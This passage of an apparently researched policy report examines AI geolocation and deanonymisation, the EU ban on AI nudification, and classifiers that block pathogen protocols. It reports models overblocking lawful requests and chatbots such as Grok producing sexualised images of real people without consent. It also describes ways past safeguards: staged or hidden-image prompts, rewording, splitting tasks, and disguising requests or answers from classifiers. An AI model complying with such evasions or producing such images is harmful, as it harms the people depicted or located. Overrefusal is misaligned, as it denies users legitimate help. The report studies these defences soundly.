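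A regulator who tests a model with one plain question could badly underestimate it, because a model that declines to locate a photo may still be able to. When Mao and colleagues let models reply "I do not know" on 80 other Street View locations, GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points because it gave no location for most of them, but it averaged 4,324 on the ones it answered. Luo and colleagues took the photos for which Claude Sonnet 4 had given no usable address and asked it to reason through the visual clues first. It then gave an address for about 85 percent of them, though fewer than 4 percent of those photos were placed within 1,850 feet of the correct location.

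### Finding a person from what they write

Text can also reveal who a person is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names, handles and links from the summary, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 users correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the rest.

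People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. Their more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The agent probably identified 9 of 33 scientists and got 2 wrong. An earlier researcher had split the same job into harmless-looking tasks to get past the model's safeguards, but this agent didn't need that workaround.

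The main change is the cost. A skilled investigator could follow the same clues, but it might take hours, whereas the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, so 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. Anthropic found a similar saving in time when it tested models on made-up social media posts. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read a typical set of about 37,000 words, while Claude Mythos Preview assessed it in about 11 minutes.

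Someone with a person's name can search for their address on a people-search site. About one in ten of the names the agent gave for Hacker News users was wrong, and these errors put bystanders at risk, as misidentified faces do.

### Giving the city but not the street

It is hard to remove a model's knowledge of what places look like, so a provider might instead have it answer less precisely when a photo is sensitive. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models do this unprompted. Human annotators decided how much a model should reveal about the location of each of 1,200 photos: the exact place, only the city or country, or nothing useful. They would usually allow the exact place for a famous landmark, but nothing useful for a political protest, to protect the people in the picture.

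The best model matched the annotators on 49.7 percent of the photos, compared with about a third for random choice. GPT-5 usually erred by revealing too much (47.6 percent of the photos, versus 7.1 percent where it revealed too little). Claude Sonnet 4 usually erred by revealing too little (39.2 percent, versus 11.5 percent where it revealed too much).

Most of the models revealed more when asked follow-up questions. Yang and colleagues asked first for the country, then for the city, and so on. For photos whose owners had apparently not meant to show the place, OpenAI's o3 gave an exact location 34.7 percent of the time when asked once and 97.2 percent of the time when asked in steps. It did so only 16.8 percent of the time when the researchers hid their instructions in a second image, a known jailbreak. The model seems to have resisted requests that looked like an attack but answered them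 when they came up in ordinary conversation.

Part of the problem is that models can identify the right level of location detail more often than they keep to it. GPT-5 chose the right level for 64.7 percent of the photos in a multiple-choice test with written guidance, but kept to it in only 45.3 percent of its free answers. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in four small open-weight models. A simple statistical readout of a model's internal state just before it answered could predict the right level more often than the model gave it.

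Chen and colleagues then compared ways of controlling how much the models revealed. Adding a written privacy policy to Llama 3.2's prompt reduced the share of answers that revealed too much from 40.7 to 23.9 percent, but nearly doubled the share that revealed too little, from 20.6 to 40.7 percent. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal state as it answers, reduced both shares from their original levels, to 28.0 and 17.7 percent. Steering improved all four models, but they still matched the annotators on only 54 to 59 percent of the photos. Even when the researchers supplied the correct level of disclosure and the model only had to follow it, agreement rose only to 65 to 74 percent.

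Larger models may well do better, but these results suggest that a provider legally required to give the city and withhold the street would often break that rule, and would also frustrate many users who had done nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues tried other defences, with little success. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled the requests safe every time, and when the obvious clues were blurred, the model could still use others.

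### Laws written for location data

Privacy statutes mostly regulate location data that a business collects or sells. California's privacy act gives extra protection to "precise geolocation", which Luo and colleagues summarise as data derived from a device that can place someone within 1,850 feet. That definition fits a phone's GPS log well but less clearly fits a model's guess from a picture, although a lawyer could argue that a phone photo is data from a device. The act also largely excludes information that people have made public themselves, such as a holiday photo on an open social media account. Virginia's definition refers to information "derived from technology", which sounds broad enough to include an inference, but it excludes the content of communications, which may include a chatbot's reply.

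The answer changes if a company keeps what it infers. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that an inference is personal information when a business draws it to build a profile of a consumer, even if it started from public data. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that social media platforms might make money from locations inferred from users' photos. California's law would probably apply to such a platform but not to a chatbot that answers one question and builds no profile.

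The US Federal Trade Commission's best-known location cases also concern data from phones. In 2024 it barred the data broker X-Mode from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship, and it acted against another broker, Gravy Analytics, later that year. The agency could try to use its general power over unfair practices against a chatbot provider, since a person in someone else's upload cannot avoid the harm. Neither case tested that argument.

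The GDPR is the law that most plausibly covers inference. It protects any information relating to an identifiable person, however it was obtained, so a model's statement that the woman in a photo is staying in a certain hotel is personal data. It also treats some users differently. Member states must make exemptions for journalism, and the regulation does not apply to purely personal activities, which could exempt a stalker who looks up a location and tells nobody. A company that provides the means for such activities is not exempt, but the GDPR doesn't specify how precise its answers may be. The company has to weigh the user's interests against those of the person in the photo, usually knowing very little about either.

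Some laws restrict the disclosure of home addresses. New Jersey's Daniel's Law, named after a federal judge's son whom a gunman killed at the family's home in 2020, lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that a business stop disclosing their addresses within ten business days. California's Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Both laws apply to the businesses that hold the data, and a model with web search can't find an address that no site publishes any more.

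Laws against stalking and doxing (publishing someone's personal details so that others will harass them) apply to the person who acts. The US federal stalking statute requires a course of conduct and a harmful intent, such as to harass, intimidate or injure. California's doxing law also depends on intent. A court can establish intent afterwards from messages, witnesses and a pattern of behaviour. A chatbot has none of this evidence when a user uploads a photo and asks where it was taken.

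### What providers forbid

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid users to monitor or profile people, or to gather or spread sensitive information about them, without their authorisation. The rule is sensible but, like the criminal law, hard to apply, because a request rarely shows whether the person in the photo has agreed.

Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity uses, ordered by risk, for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. The list classes "open source intelligence", which includes identifying people from public sources, as low-risk dual use, a category Anthropic does not consider highly concerning. Anthropic prohibits writing stalkerware, software that secretly reports what a phone does and often where it is. It therefore treats tracking a device as far more dangerous than identifying a person.

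That ranking is reasonable for security work. A tester checking whether criminals could trick a company's staff has to find out who works there, and attackers can do this without AI. Anthropic designed these classifiers to stop cyberattacks, and the list doesn't mention home addresses or photos. The classifiers still block a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, so an investigator might be refused for reasons unrelated to privacy.

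Providers also look for abuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and surveillance is one of its seven categories. Providers can more easily notice an organised operation, which produces a lot of traffic, than a stalker, who may need only one good answer.

### One question from three users

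A woman posts a photo of herself on the balcony of a holiday flat, with a harbour behind her. A year later she has forgotten the village's name, so she uploads the photo to a chatbot and asks where it was taken. Her former partner had found the photo on the day she posted it and asked the chatbot the same question. A journalist also asks it about a still from a war video, in which a man stands on a balcony while smoke rises over a harbour, to check whether the attack happened where the caption says it did.

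The narrowest rule that separates these three users might read as follows:

> A provider must not let its system identify where a photo was taken more precisely than the town if the photo shows an identifiable person or a private home, the user is not that person and does not have their consent, and the user wants the location in order to find or follow that person.

The rule applies only if all three conditions hold, as they do for the former partner.

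| Condition | Owner | Journalist | Former partner | What the model can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photo shows an identifiable person or a home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually visible |
| The user is someone else and has no consent | No | Yes | Yes | Only what the user claims |
| The user wants to find that person | No | No | Yes | Only what the user claims |

The model can check only one condition for itself, and it is the same for all three users. The model could ask users for their reasons, but the former partner could falsely claim to be the person in the photo or a reporter. The provider could compare the photo with a live selfie to test the first claim, but this privacy safeguard would itself require checking users' faces. The photo's date would also help, since a photo from a holiday that ended a year ago puts almost nobody at risk. But social media platforms often strip the date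 from the file, and users can change it.

Without the conditions that the model can't see, the rule depends only on content and forbids any answer more precise than the town if the photo shows a person or a home. The owner still gets her answer, but the journalist needs the exact building, and the caption already names the town. Bellingcat's test included a small example of this kind of refusal, when GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation tool, rejected four of the 52 photos as "not suitable for geolocation". The former partner learns the name of the village, which may be enough to find the person if the village has one harbour and thirty holiday flats. A limit based on population would be fairer than one based on towns, though it would make the answer less useful to the owner.

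Verified access could give the journalist the exact location. It would suit a large newsroom better than the freelancers and volunteers who do much of this work, and providers would have to decide who counts as a journalist. Monitoring could help against the former partner, who may come back with more photos of the same woman and eventually ask for her address. Until that request, though, the account could look much like that of a husband organizing family photos.

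A rule against giving out the home address of a named private person would be easier to apply, because the request itself shows what the user wants. The woman knows her own address, and the journalist rarely needs a private person's. The rule would still hinder some people with good reasons, such as a process server or an old friend with a wedding invitation, but most of them have other ways to find the address.

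## Sexual images of real people: the European ban that reaches general models

The EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers general-purpose chatbots and image generators as well as specialised apps, and it is probably the most detailed law so far on a single operation of generative AI. Like a rule against locating people from photos, it is hard to apply because it depends on whether the person pictured has consented, which a model cannot verify.

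### What people made with Grok

A "nudify" app analyses the outline of a clothed body in an ordinary photo and, within seconds, replaces the body with a synthetic naked one (Euronews, 2026). The result is a guess about what the person looks like undressed, but it can be photorealistic.

Small, obscure companies run many of these apps. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, the German site netzpolitik.org's guide to the ban, Köver (2026) attributes the largest wave of public attention to Grok, a general chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users asked Grok to undress women in pictures other people had posted, often by putting them in bikinis. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised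 images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Both organisations extrapolated from samples, and the campaign group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The estimates therefore don't support Euronews's statement that Grok generated millions of sexually explicit images.

In January 2026 the European Commission, the UK communications regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. The Commission relied on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that this law can deal with Grok, which is part of a large platform, but doesn't cover a standalone nudify app. Michael McNamara, who helped steer a revision of the AI Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews that the revision offered an opportunity to fill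 the gap. The Parliament backed a ban by 569 votes to 45, according to heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*, and negotiators agreed on a deal in May. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, and these have applied since 2 December 2026.

### Two ways to break the ban

The first prohibition covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Both apply to anyone who puts such a system on the market or uses it.

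A provider can break the ban by releasing a system intended to make such images. A website that advertises undressing strangers in photos breaks the ban this way, no matter how well its other filters work.

A provider can also break the ban with a system intended for something else if the system's design, training or features make the forbidden images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. After the Grok episode, few providers of image editors could plausibly say that they had not foreseen the risk. Because the outcome must also be reproducible, a provider is protected if its chatbot once draws a nude that nobody can get it to draw again, but a prompt that works half the time would count against the provider.

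Köver reads the law as banning only the part of a general system that generates the forbidden content. The wording is stricter, since it forbids placing the AI system itself on the market without the safeguards. The difference may be small in practice, because the provider can make the system lawful again by adding safeguards, without having to retrain or withdraw the model.

Recital 12, in the regulation's preamble, confirms that providers may still develop the technical capability to generate and manipulate images. A model that can draw a swimmer and a classical nude already has much of what it needs to alter a photo so that the person in it appears naked, so a rule against the capability would also affect art, medicine and fashion. The law lets a developer train such a model, and the developer's duty begins when it releases a system built on the model.

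### Which safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 lists measures at almost every layer where a provider can intervene:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- designing safe prompts and controlling outputs
- checking prompts as they arrive
- classifying and filtering content
- restricting what users may do
- detecting abuse
- acting on notices from the public

A provider does not have to adopt all of these. Its measures must be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden images. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, so a filter that blocks the word "naked" but misses an obvious synonym would presumably fail.

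The article sets a stricter standard than the recital because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images. Suppose users of a popular app make a million attempts in a month and the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of them. The provider has greatly reduced the likelihood of a forbidden image, but users have still made a thousand of these images. A court would have to decide whether that is reliable prevention. It could use the recital to interpret the article's wording, but not to replace it. Because safeguards are also compared with the state of the art, a filter that is good enough at launch may become inadequate as other providers improve theirs.

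After release, the provider must still be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. If a trick for undressing people in images spreads on a forum and the provider leaves it working for months, the provider could be in breach even if its original safeguards were good. A provider that controls its system through a website or platform may also have to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

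Developers who publish a model for anyone to download can't do this, so the recital calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, citing open-source releases as an example. According to Köver, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the modified version as a new system. The regulation does not specify which protections can survive in a model that runs on someone else's computer.

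### Who counts as a user

Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on its purpose. An advertising agency may use a badly protected image generator to make shoe advertisements, and it does not break the ban if the generator unexpectedly produces a nude. An agency does break the ban if it gets around a well-protected generator's safeguards to make a nude image of a celebrity.

Most people who make these images are probably not deployers under the AI Act, because it exempts purely personal use. The ban therefore applies to the provider of the app, but not to a pupil who uses it at home to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image.

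The pupil may still be committing a crime, and recital 15 states that the ban does not prevent prosecution under other laws. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such images and then sharing them publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm. That directive also may not cover a pupil who shows the picture to nobody, though stricter rules apply to images of children.

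### Four images near the boundary

The forbidden operation has several elements, all of which must be present. The table applies them to four images that users might ask a general chatbot to make, assuming nobody has consented.

| Image | Identifiable person? | Realistic? | Intimate parts or explicit activity? | More exposure than before? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clothed colleague, edited into an ordinary bikini | Yes | Yes | No | Not of intimate parts | No |
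| A photorealistic nude of a prime minister riding a dragon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A photorealistic nude of an invented woman | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| An ex-girlfriend's nude selfie, made brighter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first image is typical of what people made with Grok. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that neither reveal intimate parts nor depict sexually explicit activity, so the ban would not cover much of what caused the outcry. But the recital counts exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts as intimate parts, so a transparent bikini would bring the picture within the ban, and a thong might.

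The dragon does not exempt the second image from the ban, because the realism requirement applies to the person's face, voice or body, not the setting. The body also need not match the prime minister's real one. A crude cartoon of the same scene would be lawful, because the recital excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. This leaves satirists considerable freedom, although a general model may have difficulty distinguishing a detailed caricature from a credible likeness.

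The ban doesn't cover images of the invented woman because she isn't a real person. But a generator may produce a face that a viewer recognises, either by coincidence or because the user described a neighbour in detail without naming her. The new article and its recitals don't specify how many people must recognise a person, or how easily, for that person to be identifiable. A provider can check a request against a list of celebrities, but it has no similar list of private individuals.

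The fourth image is already intimate. Under paragraph 1b of the article, an edit counts as manipulation only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or alters the nature of a sexual activity, so the article permits changing the background, adding a heading or raising the contrast. If the former boyfriend asked the chatbot to remove the last of her clothes, or to turn the selfie into a sex scene, the article would forbid the result. He may still break other laws by sharing a permitted edit.

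None of the four would be forbidden if the woman consented. Her consent has to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it has to cover the generation in question. Agreeing to pose for a nude photo is not consent to an AI video based on it. Under recital 12, a system intended to make intimate images of real people should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A general chatbot can more easily refuse every such request, whether or not the person has consented. Most users would lose very little from that refusal, but they would lose more if the chatbot refused to locate any photo.

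A provider that refuses all such requests will also block some permitted uses. Medical simulations, for example, may have to show intimate parts, and the recital permits this if the patient consents, or if the patient needs treatment and cannot consent, as in an emergency. Specialised systems with their own checks can handle these uses, so a general provider can probably block them without much harm.

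### How well the safeguards work

In mid-January 2026 X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, in many cases telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent), and to 29 of 43 (67 percent) in a second round later that month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests. Many of Grok's pictures would not have met the EU's definition, because "sexualised" here includes images of people in swimwear. But the test shows that an announced restriction can work poorly, and the other chatbots' refusals suggest that better protection was already feasible.

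Other safeguards depend on how a request is worded. In October *The Guardian* asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first replied that it could not remove clothing or head coverings from photos of real people without their consent, then made the edit when asked to make the woman look more "western". Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) adds that the chatbots refused some requests to remove dresses. Hair is not an intimate part, so the EU's ban does not cover this edit, even though it may humiliate the woman. Gemini's answer is still relevant to the ban, because a provider should foresee that users will reword requests to get around its safeguards.

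Open models did worse. In July AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested the nine most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share and demonstrate models. Seven produced a fake nude when given a simple request, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Nobody had to modify the tools, so tools like these would now be at serious risk of breaking the ban in the second way. France's high commissioner for children referred the finding to the European Commission.

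OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a named or pictured person to appear naked, but Köver notes that users can get around these blocks too. All these tests involved few images or few tools. They can show that a provider has hardly any protection, but not whether a good filter fails once in a hundred attempts or once in a hundred thousand, and that difference could decide whether the provider's safeguards are adequate.

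### The first days of enforcement

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation with Benjamin Shultz for Indicator. The sites' main response to the law seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirm they have consent. One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

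To avoid using a real person's photo without consent, the two journalists gave ten sites a photorealistic AI-generated image of a woman who does not exist. No site rejected the image because of its content, eight began to undress the woman without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. This is strong evidence that the sites check very little. It is weaker as legal evidence, because the woman was not an identifiable person and the nude was therefore not a forbidden image. In theory, a site could have a filter that protects only real people.

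This is hard for a regulator to test, because uploading a stranger's photo would create the kind of image the law is meant to prevent, while the output from a consenting volunteer's photo would be lawful. Recital 13 allows red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output, for systems that might generate child abuse material, where national law provides a defence, but there is no equivalent provision for images of adults. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how these sites process pictures or a legally protected way to test them with photos that people donate for the purpose. Testing with a donated photo would at least show whether a site asks for any evidence of consent beyond a ticked box.

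The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into very large platforms, with some exceptions. Grok would fall under the AI Office on both grounds. National authorities are responsible for small websites that run somebody else's model. These include two of the sites in the Indicator test, which sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

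The national authorities are not equally ready. Germany's Federal Network Agency has more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, according to Köver. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only about five months before the ban began. On the first day of the ban, the Austrian Green party complained that Austria had not yet named an authority (Grüne, 2026). A national regulator told Tech Policy Press in June that it was too early to know which procedures would apply (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

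The usual maximum fine for banned practices applies (€35 million or 7 percent of turnover), but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two figures. A nudify site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, which might not deter it. An order to withdraw the system would hurt it more, if the authority could find the operator and enforce the order.

The European Commission has begun with the companies through which users reach these tools. Its press release of 2 December, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, announces requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act. The Commission also opened a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises, and people can take a case directly to court. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans, which complement its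 2025 guidelines on the older bans, are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Apple and Google already prohibit nudify apps, but Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could access 135 apps capable of undressing people or putting them in explicit videos. Users had downloaded these apps 5.5 billion times. Many of those users probably wanted an ordinary photo or video editor, so a ban on dedicated nudify apps alone would have missed much of the problem. Apps that the stores later removed still worked on the test phones.

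### Rules on tools, images and publication

The US and the UK intervene at different points. The table compares what each does about fake intimate images of adults.

| | EU | US federal law | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a tool | Banned if intended for such images or inadequately protected | Not covered by the Take It Down Act | New criminal offences |
| Making an image and keeping it | Largely left to national law | Not covered by the Take It Down Act | Criminal offence |
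| Publishing an image | Member states must criminalise it by June 2027, with conditions | Criminal offence | Criminal offence |
| Deadline for platforms to remove it | None fixed | 48 hours | 48 hours |

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Someone who uses software to turn a colleague's photo into a nude image and keeps the result to himself does not break the act, and neither does the company whose software he used.

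Under this approach, nobody has to predict what a model might produce. By the time a platform receives a removal request, the image exists and the victim can say that she did not consent. But she must first discover the image. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 50 of them, including 46 women. For 22, they found pages that placed a link to a nudify tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. A removal deadline does little against such a page, because there may be no fake image to remove until a visitor follows the link and makes one.

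The UK now has rules at each of these points. It criminalised sharing fake intimate images in 2024, and creating or requesting them in early 2026. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is police guidance on further offences that cover the tools. UK law on intimate images can also cover a person shown only in underwear, so an edited picture of a colleague in lingerie may be a crime in London but fall outside the EU's ban on AI systems. Criminal law suits a user or developer who acts deliberately. The EU's duty to maintain adequate safeguards also covers a large company that never wanted its chatbot to undress anyone but did too little to stop it.

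### Objections to the European ban

Providers can reasonably complain that they do not know what "adequate" means. The regulation gives no test set or maximum failure rate, and a company could face a large fine because a regulator judges that its filter has fallen behind the state of the art. But if the regulation set a fixed number, providers could tune their filters to the official test, and a rate that seems tolerable for a small app could mean thousands of victims for a large one. The Commission's guidelines may make the standard clearer, though like those of 2025 they would not bind a court. For now, the vague wording is a bigger problem for a careful provider with a few failures than for a nudify site, which is in breach however "adequate" is interpreted.

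Open-source developers object to being held responsible for what others do. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* supports a ban on AI that people can use for sexual deepfakes, and notes that they use general software such as face-swapping apps as well as dedicated tools. But Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch also warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by third parties, which could paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. The law covers only what users can do "without requiring significant technical modification". This answers much of the objection, because a developer is not responsible for a stranger who retrains the model, but it does not protect a developer whose image editor undresses people as soon as someone downloads it. Shultz and colleagues,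 by contrast, criticise the law for not covering the misuse of open-weight models fully enough.

The third objection concerns freedom of expression. Recital 14 accepts that the bans interfere with it, and with the freedom to run a business, but defends them as closely tailored. They cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people, only increases in nudity or explicitness, and only images made without consent. Providers of general systems need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. These limits are a good answer to the charge that the EU has outlawed nudity in art. But providers may still refuse to generate lawful images, such as the naked caricature of a minister that recital 12 allows a cartoonist to make, because they face a large penalty for letting through a forbidden image and none for refusing a lawful one.

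## Pathogen protocols: how classifiers block one task, and how well

The tests of image generators could not show how rarely a good filter fails. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on this for a different operation, writing instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. A rule against this operation doesn't depend on anyone's consent. The request and the answer usually show whether a user is getting forbidden help, but not why the user wants it.

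Biologists call step-by-step instructions for an experiment a protocol. Models began to write workable protocols in late 2024, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute also found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used a model as for those who had only the internet. Models can also help troubleshoot experiments. On a test about mistakes in unpublished lab procedures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 48 percent in 2026, while the 80th-percentile score among 12 biologists with PhDs was 36 percent.

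Growing a pathogen takes much more than writing a feasible protocol, and nobody knows exactly how much more. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it turned on its biological safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The companies set these rules themselves, and Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet commitments in its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

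### From a written rule to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method of the same name. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For example, a constitution on chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would refuse too much.

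A classifier needs far more examples than a list of rules contains, so the developers generate them with a "helpful-only" language model, one not trained to refuse requests. This model writes requests in every category and then harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, and they add a pool of ordinary harmless exchanges. They then train a language model on all of this to tell forbidden content from permitted. If the rules change, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

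The first version used two classifiers. One read the request. The other read the answer as the main model produced it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

The threshold determines much of what lawyers would expect the wording to determine. Two companies could adopt the same constitution word for word and still enforce very different rules by choosing different thresholds.

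### The first results

Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to an untrained person who wants to make a weapon. That person needs detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row, and can't tell which answers are wrong.

In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate. None of them got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software bug that let the system send up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

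The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons and tested them on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The guarded model refused more than 95 percent of these attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

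These figures come from a test on chemistry, though they are often quoted as if they covered all weapons. The method is the same for biology, so similar performance is plausible, but the test didn't measure it. The 95 percent also refers to a fixed set of attempts, while a determined attacker keeps changing the attempt until something works. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the later work, reports that a bug bounty programme on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

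### Judging the answer together with the request

One of the two 2025 classifiers read the request and the other read the answer, and attackers learned to exploit this separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful request through harmless material so that the request classifier misses it. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the request.

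A model answers less well when it has to work through a disguise. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent on a set of very hard science questions, but only 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the loss varies so much between attacks that someone can probably find one that reduces performance less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request first, then the answer in batches, always in the context of the request. A coded answer is much easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. But this classifier was larger than the previous answer classifier, and the new system cost about 50 percent more to run.

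### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost no exchanges have anything to do with weapons, so running a strong classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first classifier can produce many false positives, because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

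The first classifier in Anthropic's cascade cost about a third as much to run as the second, and passed about 10 percent of traffic on to it. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averages about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier alone.

The first stage used more than three quarters of the remaining compute (0.33 of the 0.43 units). To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost none.

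### Probes on the model's own activations

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses these numbers as its input. The main model has computed them anyway, so the probe only has to add them up with suitable weights:

p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t. Training sets W, which contains one weight for each activation, and b, which is a constant. The sum in the brackets is a score that can be any number, and σ converts it into the probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of −3 corresponds to about 5 percent, 0 to 50 percent and 3 to about 95 percent.

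Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to this basic design. First, they averaged the scores of 16 consecutive tokens during training, because one odd token can produce a very high score. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the last token alone would give a probability above 99.9 percent, but the average score is about −1.4, which gives 20 percent.

The second change deals with a problem in the training data, where each exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless. Two exchanges may begin with the same innocent paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating that paragraph harmless in the exchange labelled harmful, and so push its estimate towards 50 percent. To avoid this, the researchers gave each token a weight in the training penalty:

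w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

In this formula z(t) is the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how much more weight high scores get than low ones. With τ = 1, the value they used, a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can therefore rate the innocent paragraph harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single one would cut off the rest of the answer.

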